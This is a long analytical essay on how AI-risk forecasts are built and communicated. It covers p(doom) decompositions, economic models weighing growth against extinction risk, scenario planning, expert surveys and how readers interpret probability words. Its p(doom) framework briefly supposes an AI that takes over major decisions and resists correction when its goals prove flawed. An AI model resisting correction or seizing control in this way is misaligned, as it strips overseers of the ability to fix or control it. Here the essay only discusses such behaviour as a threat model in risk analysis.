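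The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, divide the future according to four questions about "transformative AI", meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people:

1. Will anyone build it? (p₁ is the probability of yes.)
2. If so, will it take over the most important decisions? (p₂)
3. If it takes over, will its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start? (p₃)
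4. If its goals are good at first, will it resist correction when they later turn out to be flawed? (p₄)

Doom can happen at the third step or the fourth, so

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

In the delayed case, AI might pursue economic growth for decades while a pollutant builds up, then refuse to change course when people discover the danger.

There are three ways to avoid doom. The world can continue much as before without transformative AI, grow faster with people still in charge, or reach "cornucopia", in which a benevolent AI runs a fully automated economy. Growiec and Prettner give examples of inputs that produce similar p(doom)s, from which we can calculate the other probabilities:

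| p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ | No transformative AI | People stay in charge | Cornucopia | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 25% | 6% | 19% |
| 100%, 30%, 30%, 50% | 0% | 70% | 10.5% | 19.5% |
| 100%, 80%, 10%, 10% | 0% | 20% | 65% | 15% |

The p(doom)s are all between 15% and 20%, but the chance of cornucopia varies by a factor of ten. The inputs are only illustrations, because the economists knew of no survey in which experts were asked for them.

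In this scheme, cornucopia requires an AI takeover, on the grounds that slow human decisions would hold back growth. Anyone who counts a permanent loss of control as doom would move the 65% in the bottom row from the best column to the worst, raising p(doom) from 15% to 80%.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones studies when the benefits of AI would justify a risk of extinction. He imagines AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He made up the 1% to show how the trade-off works.

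US government agencies value the life of an average American at about $10 million. For someone with 40 years left, this is $250,000 a year, or roughly six times what an average person consumes. The expected loss of life from using the AI for another year is therefore worth 1% × 6 = 6% of consumption, while the extra growth is worth 10%. As people get richer, they value a year of life more highly relative to consumption. They should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because the expected loss then equals the benefit.

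How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number Jones calls γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, however rich people already are. People should then use the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times as high, and accept a total extinction risk of about one in three. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, they shouldn't start in either case, since 2% × 6 is more than 10%.

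Jones also considers AI that poses a one-time risk of extinction when people start using it. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | Consumption grows 10% a year | Consumption becomes infinite at once | Grows 10% a year, and death rates halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is above 1, well-being has a ceiling, so even infinite wealth justifies little more risk than fast growth does. Longer lives justify much more risk, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Halving death rates would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

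Growiec and Prettner are far more cautious. Under their preferred assumptions, which include growth of 30% a year with AI and 1.75% without it, society should accept a risk of immediate extinction only if it is below 0.28%. (One passage in their paper gives 0.0028%, but the table and the later discussion give 0.28%.) This limit applies to p₃, which is conditional on AI having already taken over, so it isn't directly comparable to someone's overall p(doom).

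They set their version of γ at 1.5. Lowering it to 1 raises the limit from 0.28% to 45%, and raising it to 2 lowers the limit to about 0.001%. They prefer a value above 1 because most studies of individual behavior support that, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how well those studies describe humanity's willingness to risk extinction.

Their assumption about the value of life matters about as much. Their results imply that they put today's consumption at roughly 47,000 times subsistence, where subsistence is the level of consumption at which life has no value in their model. People that far above subsistence already have more than 99% of the well-being that consumption can ever provide, so growth can add almost nothing. The assumption also makes a year of life worth about 430 times annual consumption, whereas Jones uses 6. Using Jones's figure in their calculation, with everything else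 unchanged, raises the limit from 0.28% to about 16%. A government whose p₃ was 5% would therefore reject AI under their valuation of life and accept it under Jones's.

### Who counts, and when to build

In weighing whether to build superintelligence, Nick Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that they have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence could keep their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy whenever

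(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, and including them could reverse the conclusion. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. The inequality compares launching now with never launching, but a government could also wait for AI to become safer. Suppose the risk is 50% today and would fall to 10% after ten years of research. Launching now would give people alive today an average of 700 years of life. Waiting would give them roughly 990, even though about 22% of them would die during the wait. If today's risk were 20%, launching now would give them 1,120 years, so waiting would be worse for them.

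Bostrom weighs a similar trade-off in his calculations and finds that the best delay is usually at most a few years. The best delay is longest when safety progress is moderate, because a long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast and useless if it is very slow. To choose a launch date, a government needs the probability of catastrophe for each possible date.

Houlden (2024), *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extends Jones's model to allow for safety progress during a pause. A correction in August 2025 fixed a coding error that had hidden some cases in which pausing was the best choice. Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives another reason for caution. Growth speeds up only once AI can do nearly every step of production, whereas an attacker may need to break only one weak link, such as the financial system or a virology laboratory. The dangers of AI could therefore arrive well before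 most of the benefits, and models in which both arrive together may make too much risk look acceptable.

### What would it be worth to reduce the risk?

Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much society should be willing to pay to remove the risk. With γ at 1, it should give up 87.5% of its consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because they assume that consumption would be growing by 30% a year. After about seven years, the remaining eighth would equal everything people consume today. To remove a 1% risk each of immediate and delayed extinction, society should give up about a quarter of its consumption.

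They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. That may be true, but these figures give the value of perfect safety, which is not available. A government also needs to know how much risk each dollar would remove.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) models both the probability of extinction and how much spending would reduce it. Its main example has a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade. Spending could eventually remove half of this risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy in this example is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, even without counting future generations. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was around 0.3%.

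Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. By his approximate rule, spending is worthwhile if the value of removing the risk, in years of consumption, multiplied by the effectiveness of spending and the number of years, is above 1. In the main example, the removable risk is 0.5% and the lives at stake are worth about 120 years of consumption, so removing the risk would be worth 0.6 years of consumption. Multiplying this by the effectiveness of spending (0.5) and the number of years (10) gives 3.

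If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the result would be 0.3 and the government should spend nothing. It should also spend nothing if the risk were 1% but spending were five times less effective, since the result would be 0.6. An official who knew only p(doom) couldn't tell whether to spend a sixth of GDP or nothing.

### When one number is enough

Defenders of p(doom) can reply that a government often needs to know only whether the risk exceeds a threshold. Suppose a safety measure costs c and would prevent a fraction r of catastrophes, each of which would be a loss of L. The measure is worth taking if p × r × L is greater than c, or

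p > c ÷ (r × L).

If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units, a testing rule that costs 1 unit and would prevent a fifth of catastrophes is worth adopting when the probability of catastrophe is above 1 ÷ (0.2 × 1,000) = 0.5%. A government whose advisers' estimates range from 2% to 60% should therefore adopt the rule whichever adviser is right. A full distribution wouldn't change that decision as long as the rule has little effect on how good the other outcomes are.

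This is a good argument for using a single number to decide on cheap precautions, but it works less well when credible estimates fall on both sides of the threshold for spending anything. In Jones's main example, that threshold is a risk of about 0.3% over ten years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, AI experts put the risk at 3% by 2100 and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. If the risk is constant, those estimates come to about 0.4% and 0.05% per decade. Only the experts' estimate would justify any spending, so a government would have good reason to find out which group was right.

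The value of further information is how much better a decision would turn out, on average, if the decision-maker had it. Suppose a regulation costs 5 and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that would be a loss of 100, so it is worth adopting if the risk is above 5%. A minister thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 30%. The average is 16%, so without more information the minister should adopt the regulation. If a study could reveal the right figure, the minister would still adopt the regulation at 30%, but would skip it at 2% and face an expected loss of 2 instead of a cost of 5. The average expected loss would fall from 5 to 3.5, so the study is worth up to 1.5.

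If the two possible figures were 8% and 24%, the average would still be 16%, but the minister would adopt the regulation either way, so the study would be worthless. The spread of an estimate therefore matters only if it includes values on both sides of a threshold.

For the largest decisions, the threshold itself depends on the rest of the distribution. When a ban has a value of 0, the highest p(doom) at which superintelligence is worth allowing is

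V(rest) ÷ (V(rest) − V(doom)).

Forecast B gives the future an average value of about 67 if humanity survives. If extinction is valued at −100, the threshold is 67 ÷ 167, or 40%, well above B's 10%. If extinction is valued at −1,000, the threshold falls to about 6%, below B's 10%. On forecast A, the average value of survival is about −2, so a ban would be slightly better even with no risk of extinction. A p(doom) below the threshold can therefore be a sound reason to proceed, but only after someone has estimated how good survival would be.

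### Do good and bad futures form two clusters?

A single number would be enough for large decisions too if nearly every future that avoided catastrophe were about equally good. V(rest) would then be the same under every policy, and policies would differ only in p and in cost. Bostrom's "Maxipok" rule of thumb, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, suits such a world. He also accepted that the concept of existential risk is less useful if likely futures vary continuously from bad to good.

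*Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction* traces the two-cluster view to a simplified story in which a very powerful AI arrives, and the result is close to utopia if people have solved the problem of aligning it and everyone dies if they haven't. The essay predicts a future more like the present, with many groups making compromises. It argues that weaker AI systems would change society first and probably make it more resilient, that an AI could be a superhuman mathematician without being superhuman at everything, and that people might be able to trade with AI systems. If any of this is right, outcomes between near-utopia and extinction deserve more of the probability.

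But even widely varied outcomes can fall into two clusters of value. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes one way this could happen, in which any reasonably good civilisation eventually works out what is best and does it. The article presents this as doubtful, because a dictator whom nobody could remove might learn what is right and not care. Alternatively, value might have a ceiling that most surviving civilisations would come close to. For instance, a future with a hundred billion free and happy people might be nearly as good as any future can be. But there seems to be no limit to how bad a future can be, so outcomes with negative value could still vary widely.

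Some use of resources may also be thousands of times better than any ordinary use, in which case nearly every future that falls short of it belongs with the failures. *Beyond Existential Risk* leaves this open but argues that different groups might divide space between them. If groups controlling 30% of resources used them in the best way, the future would have roughly 30% of its maximum value, which is in neither cluster.

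A commenter on the forum post *Against Maxipok* defends a weaker version of the two-cluster view, in which most lasting arrangements that lead away from the best futures would leave the world less than a tenth as good as it could have been. Lasting dictatorship would then belong in the same cluster as extinction, and a single probability covering both could still guide decisions. In forecast A, that probability would be 30% instead of 10%.

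Surveys of AI researchers can't settle the dispute. Respondents put a lot of probability on outcomes between the extremes, but they were judging how good AI would be for humanity. A future they would call "good on balance" might still be only a tiny fraction as good as the best possible future. That shortfall matters to a longtermist but perhaps very little to a voter who wants their grandchildren to live well.

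Forethought's *Better Futures* separates "Surviving", the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value, from "Flourishing", the expected value of the future if we avoid that loss. If Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10% of the value of the best possible future, the expected value of the future is 0.8 × 10% = 8%. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise it to 10%, while doubling Flourishing would raise it to 16%. A government would still have to find out which of these it could do and how much each would cost.

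## What do scenarios communicate, with and without probabilities?

A government can also prepare for several futures without deciding how likely each one is. In scenario planning, planners write a few contrasting stories about the future and check how their current plans would fare in each. If a plan would fail badly in one story, they can look for a change that would help there and do little harm elsewhere.

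Harford doubts that swapping p(doom)s is a good way to begin a conversation about regulation. He borrows an example from Kees van der Heijden's 1996 book on scenarios. Planners at a large mainframe manufacturer had carefully forecast how much computing power the world would want, in millions of instructions per second, but hadn't thought seriously about what kind of machine would supply it in the 1980s and 1990s.

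Suppose, using invented figures, that demand rose from 100 units to 1,000, as predicted, but mainframes' share of it fell from 90% to 5%, shrinking the mainframe business from 90 units to 50. The mainframe company would have learned of this risk from a story about customers buying laptops and game consoles, even with no probability attached. A minister who hears an accurate p(doom) of 10% could be just as badly prepared, because the number doesn't show whether the danger is a stolen virus design or a slow handover of decisions to machines.

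The example is more persuasive now that we know people bought laptops. A planner in 1975 could have written fifty scenarios about computing, and the company couldn't have prepared for them all. To decide which ones to spend money on, it would have needed at least a rough idea of how likely they were.

### Plausible and probable

*Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method of scenario planning. Planners choose an issue, list the forces that affect it, and group related forces into clusters that each lead to some outcome. For each cluster, they imagine two outcomes as extreme as possible "yet still plausible". They then pick the two clusters that are most uncertain and matter most, combine their outcomes in a two-by-two grid, and write a story for each box.

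For AI, the grid might cover whether the technology improves quickly and whether a few companies control it. The boxes are all the same size even if the stories aren't equally likely, so the grid doesn't show how likely each story is. For example, if a planner gives quick improvement a 20% chance and, independently, control by a few companies a 30% chance, the box where both happen has a 6% chance and the box where neither happens has a 56% chance.

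Planners ask for plausible outcomes because they think probabilities tie people too closely to what has happened before. Derbyshire and colleagues tested this in a simulated planning exercise about the coronavirus or the housing market in the United Kingdom. They asked some participants for extreme values that were still "probable", others for "plausible" ones and others for "surprising" ones. The first two groups gave similar values, and a follow-up found that people understood "probable" and "plausible" in much the same way. Only participants asked for surprising values gave more extreme answers.

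Calling a scenario plausible therefore probably doesn't let a writer avoid the subject of likelihood, because readers may well take the word to mean "fairly likely". The experiment doesn't show that the surprising values were better guides to the future, since a wider range can also include more outcomes that will never happen.

### The argument over climate scenarios

In 2001, climate researchers argued publicly about whether scenarios should come with probabilities. The year before, a team led by Nebojša Nakićenović had written 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. The team deliberately gave none of them a probability. The panel then used the scenarios to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100.

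Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, objected in *Nature* to scenarios without probabilities, arguing that a government would respond differently to 5.8°C of warming if the chance were one in three than if it were one in a thousand. He expected decision-makers to supply their own probabilities if the experts didn't, perhaps by treating every scenario as equally likely, and he thought the experts' guesses would be better informed.

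Even "equally likely" has more than one meaning here. The 40 scenarios belonged to four families, and 17 were in a family with very rapid economic growth. That family gets a probability of 42.5% if every scenario is equally likely, but 25% if every family is. This is another example of partition dependence, and neither figure reflects the team's beliefs about the world.

Arnulf Grübler and Nakićenović replied that natural scientists can get probabilities from repeated measurements, but nobody can rerun a century of politics and invention. Emissions depend on choices that people haven't made yet. They feared that subjective probabilities would make expert opinion look like science and lead people to dismiss the uncertainty.

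Schneider's prediction about readers held up well. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained, also in *Nature*, that people were treating a scenario with very high emissions as "business as usual", although it was originally meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future.

Grübler and Nakićenović's argument against assigning probabilities is stronger when the uncertainty is about human choices. A government deciding whether to tax carbon gains little from an expert's probability that it will do so. But their argument doesn't apply to how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, which no government chooses. AI scenarios usually involve both kinds of uncertainty. An author can give a probability that present methods will lead to superintelligence soon, then describe what would happen under each policy without guessing which one governments will adopt.

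### The chart of extinction and abundance

In June 2025 two researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published a chart of American GDP per person since 1870. Wynne and Derr, in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, continued it to 2050 with four lines:

- Incomes keep growing at about 1.9% a year, as they have for 150 years.
- AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade.
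- AI surpasses human intelligence and ends scarcity, and the line shoots upwards.
- AI surpasses human intelligence and turns on people, and GDP falls to zero.

Wynne and Derr gave no probability for any of these scenarios. They wrote that there was "little empirical evidence" for putting much weight on either extreme, and they considered the small boost more reasonable. That boost would leave the average American only a few thousand dollars a year better off in 2050.

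The chart reached a much larger audience through the *Financial Times*, where Thornhill's *Who's right about AI* described the scenarios and repeated the warning about the lack of evidence. By February 2026, a post on X was presenting the newspaper's chart as a 50% chance that humanity would be wiped out and a 50% chance of abundance. gentic.news' *FT's AI Risk Chart Sparks Debate* (2026) put the 50% in its headline. It said the split might be metaphorical but also discussed how investors should respond if the 50% was genuine.

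Neither half of that claim comes from Wynne and Derr. Dividing the probability equally among their four futures would give 25% for extinction. The post left out the two ordinary futures, which the researchers took most seriously, and divided all the probability between the two they took least seriously.

One post and one weak news site are too little evidence to tell how common the mistake was, and other readers described the chart correctly. *达拉斯联储AI预测图引争议* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, traced the chart to the Dallas Fed and reported which line the researchers favoured. It still concluded that the small boost was a placebo for markets and managers, and that people should focus on the two extremes. Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, complained that the extreme lines came from no model but shared a chart with 150 years of economic data. Wynne and Derr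 had called both lines hypothetical, but only in the text, and a chart can easily circulate without its text. A note beside the two lines, such as "we put little weight on these", would have stayed with the chart and required no percentage.

The choice of lines also left a large gap. The 0.3 points came from the bottom of a range by economists at Goldman Sachs, whose median estimate was 1.5 points and whose highest was 3. If incomes rose in line with productivity, ten years of these boosts would make people about 3%, 16% and 34% richer than on the old trend. The chart shows only the 3%, so a reader sees nothing between a barely visible improvement and infinite wealth. Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* reports that Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank had pointed out another missing outcome, in which AI is "a damp squib", with negligible gains and a collapse in the value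 of AI companies.

### Names that suggest a probability

A scenario's name can suggest how likely it is. In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute published an economic model by Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) with "modest", "substantial" and "extreme" scenarios. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, and the economy grows by 15% a year.

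In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) argue that growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Part of their evidence is that even Anthropic's model reaches such growth only in its extreme scenario. This is a fair point if "extreme" means improbable, but the word could instead describe the size of the change, and a very large change might still be quite likely. Their argument would be stronger if they ignored the scenario's name and asked whether AI can take over half of cognitive work by 2030.

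In February 2025, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, set out two scenarios for AI, one of incremental change and one of transformative change. He returned to the subject a year later in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr 2026). The text printed in World Commerce Review as *What will AI mean for the labour market?* notes that predictions run from utopian to apocalyptic and that the debate changes quickly. It introduces the scenarios as "a way to think through" the possible effects.

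In the speech, Barr also gives a forecast in words, that AI will transform the economy and that governments and businesses will struggle to adjust. Listeners therefore don't have to guess from the scenarios what he expects, though they can still disagree about how large a change "transformative" means. Central bankers have an extra reason to be careful with percentages, because investors trade on what they say.

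### What did 23% mean?

Adding numbers to scenarios creates a different problem if readers misunderstand what the numbers measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys more than 300 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. One of its first questions, in 2025, described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030:

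- **Slow progress:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and shortens years of research to months or days.

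*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) asked experts "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario in 2030 as "best matching the general level of AI progress". It did not ask how likely each scenario was, but the institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress.

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected to the scenarios and later added objections to how the institute had reported the answers. A share of votes isn't a probability, since a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may think the candidate is almost certain to win.

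Suppose an expert believes there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, the expert expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, 10% of the panel will say "rapid" anyway. The share the expert should expect, on average, is

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%.

The institute scores these answers by squared error, which rewards people for giving this average. Under the same assumptions about the panel, an expert who answered 23% would put the chance of rapid progress at only about 16%. Other assumptions would give other results. Someone sure that the panel would split evenly would answer 50%, as would someone who saw a 50% chance of progress so rapid that every panellist would agree.

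The experts may not have made any such calculation. The question and its descriptions filled three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted to answering as though asked for a probability. The answers don't show whether many others did the same, but if they did, the published 23% might be close to what experts believed after all.

One of the report's authors, speaking personally, defended the design on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, which would make a plain probability impossible to score. A panel vote, the author argued, settles the question and lets the institute reward accuracy. The author agreed to add the words "best matching" but at first maintained that the results could be expressed as probabilities. By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report, which now gives 23% as the share of panellists whom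 the average expert expects to choose "rapid". One of the institute's researchers also pointed out that the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence.

Both sides had a good case, and the institute could satisfy them by asking experts for their own probability of each scenario and, separately, for a prediction of the panel's vote. Readers would learn what experts believe from the first answer, and researchers could score the second.

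Bouchard's complaint about the scenarios is harder to settle. People who expected less than "slow progress" had no option that matched their view, and the label may have encouraged them to treat a good deal of progress as the minimum. The institute's author replied that they could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some people thought AI had already reached that level. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a later survey that instead asked when the rapid scenario would arrive, so respondents didn't have to choose among three scenarios for 2030.

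### Forecasts inside each scenario

Scenarios become more useful when forecasters say what they expect in each one. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked 69 economists how likely each scenario was and how fast the economy would grow if it came true. The survey defined the right scenario as the one a panel of experts would choose.

| Scenario for 2030 | Economists' average probability | Median forecast of annual growth, 2045–49 |
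|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.8% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.5% |

Weighting each growth rate by its probability gives about 2.6%, close to the 2.5% that the economists forecast when asked about growth directly. A reader who disagrees with the economists about AI but trusts them about growth can replace the probabilities in the middle column and repeat the calculation. Someone certain of rapid progress would get 3.5%. Readers might well want to change the probabilities, because economists on the LEAP panel gave the rapid scenario a median of 20% in February 2026, twice the median among these 69. However, the two groups had different members, and many of the 69 had answered months earlier.

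The scenarios account for little of the experts' uncertainty about economic growth. Karger and colleagues split the variance in forecasts of growth around 2050, a measure of how spread out the forecasts are, into three parts. Among all the experts, learning whether AI progress had been rapid would remove only about 5% of the variance. Disagreement between experts about growth within the same scenario accounted for another 26%, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for 69%. The researchers capped growth at 10% a year in this calculation, so it probably understates how much the rapid scenario matters to people who expect explosive growth. Even so, a government that knew which scenario was coming would know little about its economic effects.

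In May and June 2026 the institute asked LEAP's members about risks in the same way. Its definition of a catastrophe was the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians:

| Forecast | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
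| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk | about 30% | 67% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The institute summarised the risk of catastrophe as roughly five times as high with rapid AI progress. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the risk is more than twelve times as high. The forecasters explained that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity.

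The experts were also more worried about democracy if AI progress is rapid. Of the ten largest economies, the Economist Intelligence Unit classes only China and Russia as authoritarian, and without any assumption about AI, the median expert expected roughly the same number in 2040. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert saw about a 25% chance that at least two more would be authoritarian by then. Someone who asked only for a p(doom) would probably not learn about this danger or about the extra $24 billion in cybercrime.

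These figures partly satisfy both sides of the climate argument. The experts put a number on the risk within each scenario, as Schneider wanted, and readers can decide how likely each scenario is. Someone who considers slow and rapid progress equally likely, and rules out anything in between, would put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 6%. Most people would also want a figure for moderate progress.

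AI might progress slowly because the technology is harder than expected, because of a war, or because governments have agreed on strict rules, and the danger later in the century would differ in each case. The experts were averaging over all such reasons, so a minister shouldn't conclude that slowing AI down would cut the risk from 10% to 2%. To find out what a particular policy would achieve, the institute would have to ask about that policy.

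### Adding surprises to a risk assessment

Derbyshire and colleagues want to add scenarios to an ordinary risk assessment. Assessors would still estimate probabilities and judge how strong the knowledge behind them is. They would then run a scenario exercise to imagine surprising outcomes, because a low probability based on weak knowledge is a poor reason to ignore a possible disaster.

Risk assessments sometimes include an "other" category for everything nobody has thought of. Derbyshire and colleagues consider this honest but not much help, since people can't prepare for "other". They would use the exercise to move as many possibilities as they can out of that category and describe them. Maya could do the same with the 45% she calls "mixed". She might ask which outcome in that row would surprise her most, think of a decade of mass unemployment followed by a recovery, and then decide how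 much of the 45% to assign to it.

For each new scenario, forecasters have to read another description and answer every question again. The 2026 survey of economists already took eight hours on average with three scenarios, and LEAP's designers worry that longer surveys produce worse answers. Planners can limit the number by choosing scenarios that call for different actions, and by looking for signs that would show which one is happening. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, tracks the same factors across all its AI scenarios, including how much computing power is available and how fiercely organisations compete. If computing power became scarce, for example, readers would have a reason to give more weight to the slower scenarios, whether or not those scenarios had been assigned probabilities.

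## How well do readers understand each format?

Psychologists have tested whether readers understand a percentage, table or scenario as its author meant it, mostly with forecasts of weather, climate and elections, and with medical risks. No published experiment appears to have given people the same AI forecast in different formats and checked what they understood. The closest study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), is about persuasion. It reports that a Harvard audience's median estimate of existential risk, assuming that AI develops unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and discussion. Everyone attended the same event, so the result can't show whether the format of a forecast matters.

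Findings about how people interpret words such as "unlikely" should carry over to AI better than findings about how people use weather forecasts. People who see weather forecasts every day can learn from experience what to do about a 30% chance of rain, but nobody can learn that way from forecasts of extinction. Experience probably matters less for how people interpret words.

### "Likely" and "very unlikely"

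The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) officially defines the probability words in its reports. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports*, asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, a few of them reworded. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best guess of the probability the report's authors intended, and the lowest and highest values those authors could have meant.

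One group had no guidance, and another could open the IPCC's table of meanings at any time. The last two columns of the table below show the share of each group whose lowest and highest values both fell within the official range.

| Phrase | Official meaning | Without the table | With the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 3% | 6% |
| Likely | above 66% | 8% | 16% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 9% | 24% |
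| Very unlikely | below 10% | 5% | 8% |

Readers mostly erred towards 50%. In both groups, about half thought that even the lowest probability consistent with "very unlikely" was above 10%. If an expert who gave extinction a 5% chance called it "very unlikely", those readers would think the expert meant more than 10%.

The test was strict, since a reader who took "very likely" to mean 88% to 97% would fail it. Three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a second negative. One described it as very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent", and some readers may have lost track of whether more frequent heat waves were likely or unlikely.

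Readers understand probability words better when the numbers are printed beside them than when the numbers are in a separate table. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Some people saw sentences along with the table, while others saw the numbers in the sentences themselves, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The second group's answers matched the official meanings more often and varied less between languages. Part of this improvement must come from people copying the number in front of them, but those people have at least understood the forecast.

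The IPCC could also change its definitions to fit ordinary usage. Ranges based on how Americans use the words matched around 40% of British and Australian readers' interpretations, compared with 26% for the official ranges.

Numbers are especially useful when readers disagree about the subject. *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, Por and Broomell, 2012) found that people's interpretations of words for probability were related to their ideology and views on climate change. Adding numbers helped readers whatever their views. Readers who already consider AI researchers doomers or visionaries might similarly interpret "a serious risk" according to those opinions.

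These findings probably apply to AI fairly well. One of the IPCC's sentences was about an abrupt change in ocean circulation this century, which, like an AI catastrophe, will happen once or not at all. But Budescu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people interpret the same word differently depending on how severe the event is, and none of the IPCC's sentences described an event as severe as extinction.

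### "Unlikely" or "a small probability"?

On the IPCC's scale, the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 would be "exceptionally unlikely", and Hinton's 10% to 20% would be "unlikely". Many people would be surprised to hear what Hinton warns of called "unlikely", even if they knew the official range for that word.

Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, studied this kind of difference in eight experiments with 4,150 participants. In one of them, 481 people in the UK read forecasts containing either "it is unlikely" or "there is a small possibility". On average, they took the phrases to mean 24% and 19%, so "unlikely" suggested a slightly higher probability. Yet the phrases directed their attention in opposite ways:

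| What participants did | "It is unlikely" | "There is a small possibility" |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a reason why the event would not happen | 97% | 20% |
| Chose a sea-level rise that no model had predicted | 60% | 11% |
| Thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues | 48% | 22% |

In a later experiment with 802 people, a forecast of 10% to 33% drew attention to the event happening, as the phrase "a small probability" did. The wording didn't detectably change how concerned people were.

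Calling extinction from AI "unlikely" may therefore lead listeners to think of reasons it won't happen, while giving it "a 10% chance" may lead them to think about how it could, even though both descriptions are accurate. The wording had less effect on perceived agreement among scientists when a forecast went beyond what participants expected, so it may also have less effect on people who find extinction from AI far-fetched.

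People can also understand a word but mistake what it measures. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) gives an example from medicine. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer put processed meat in Group 1, its category for things known to cause cancer. The category reflects how strong the evidence is, not how much the risk rises, but the announcement didn't make this clear and caused widespread alarm. Readers could similarly mistake Lohn's Plausibility figures for probabilities.

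A reader may ask a chatbot what an expert meant by "unlikely", which adds another step at which the meaning can change. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) gave 11 probability phrases to 19 language models. Most models translated consistently between words and numbers, but a few did no better than chance. When the researchers asked for explanations as well as numbers, each model's answers varied less, but the models differed more from one another.

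### The chance of winning and the share of the vote

Readers also misunderstand numbers, particularly when they have to keep two percentages apart. Election forecasters can report a candidate's chance of winning or expected share of the vote. A candidate with a small lead in expected vote share can be much more likely to win, just as a runner who is slightly faster than a rival may win most of their races.

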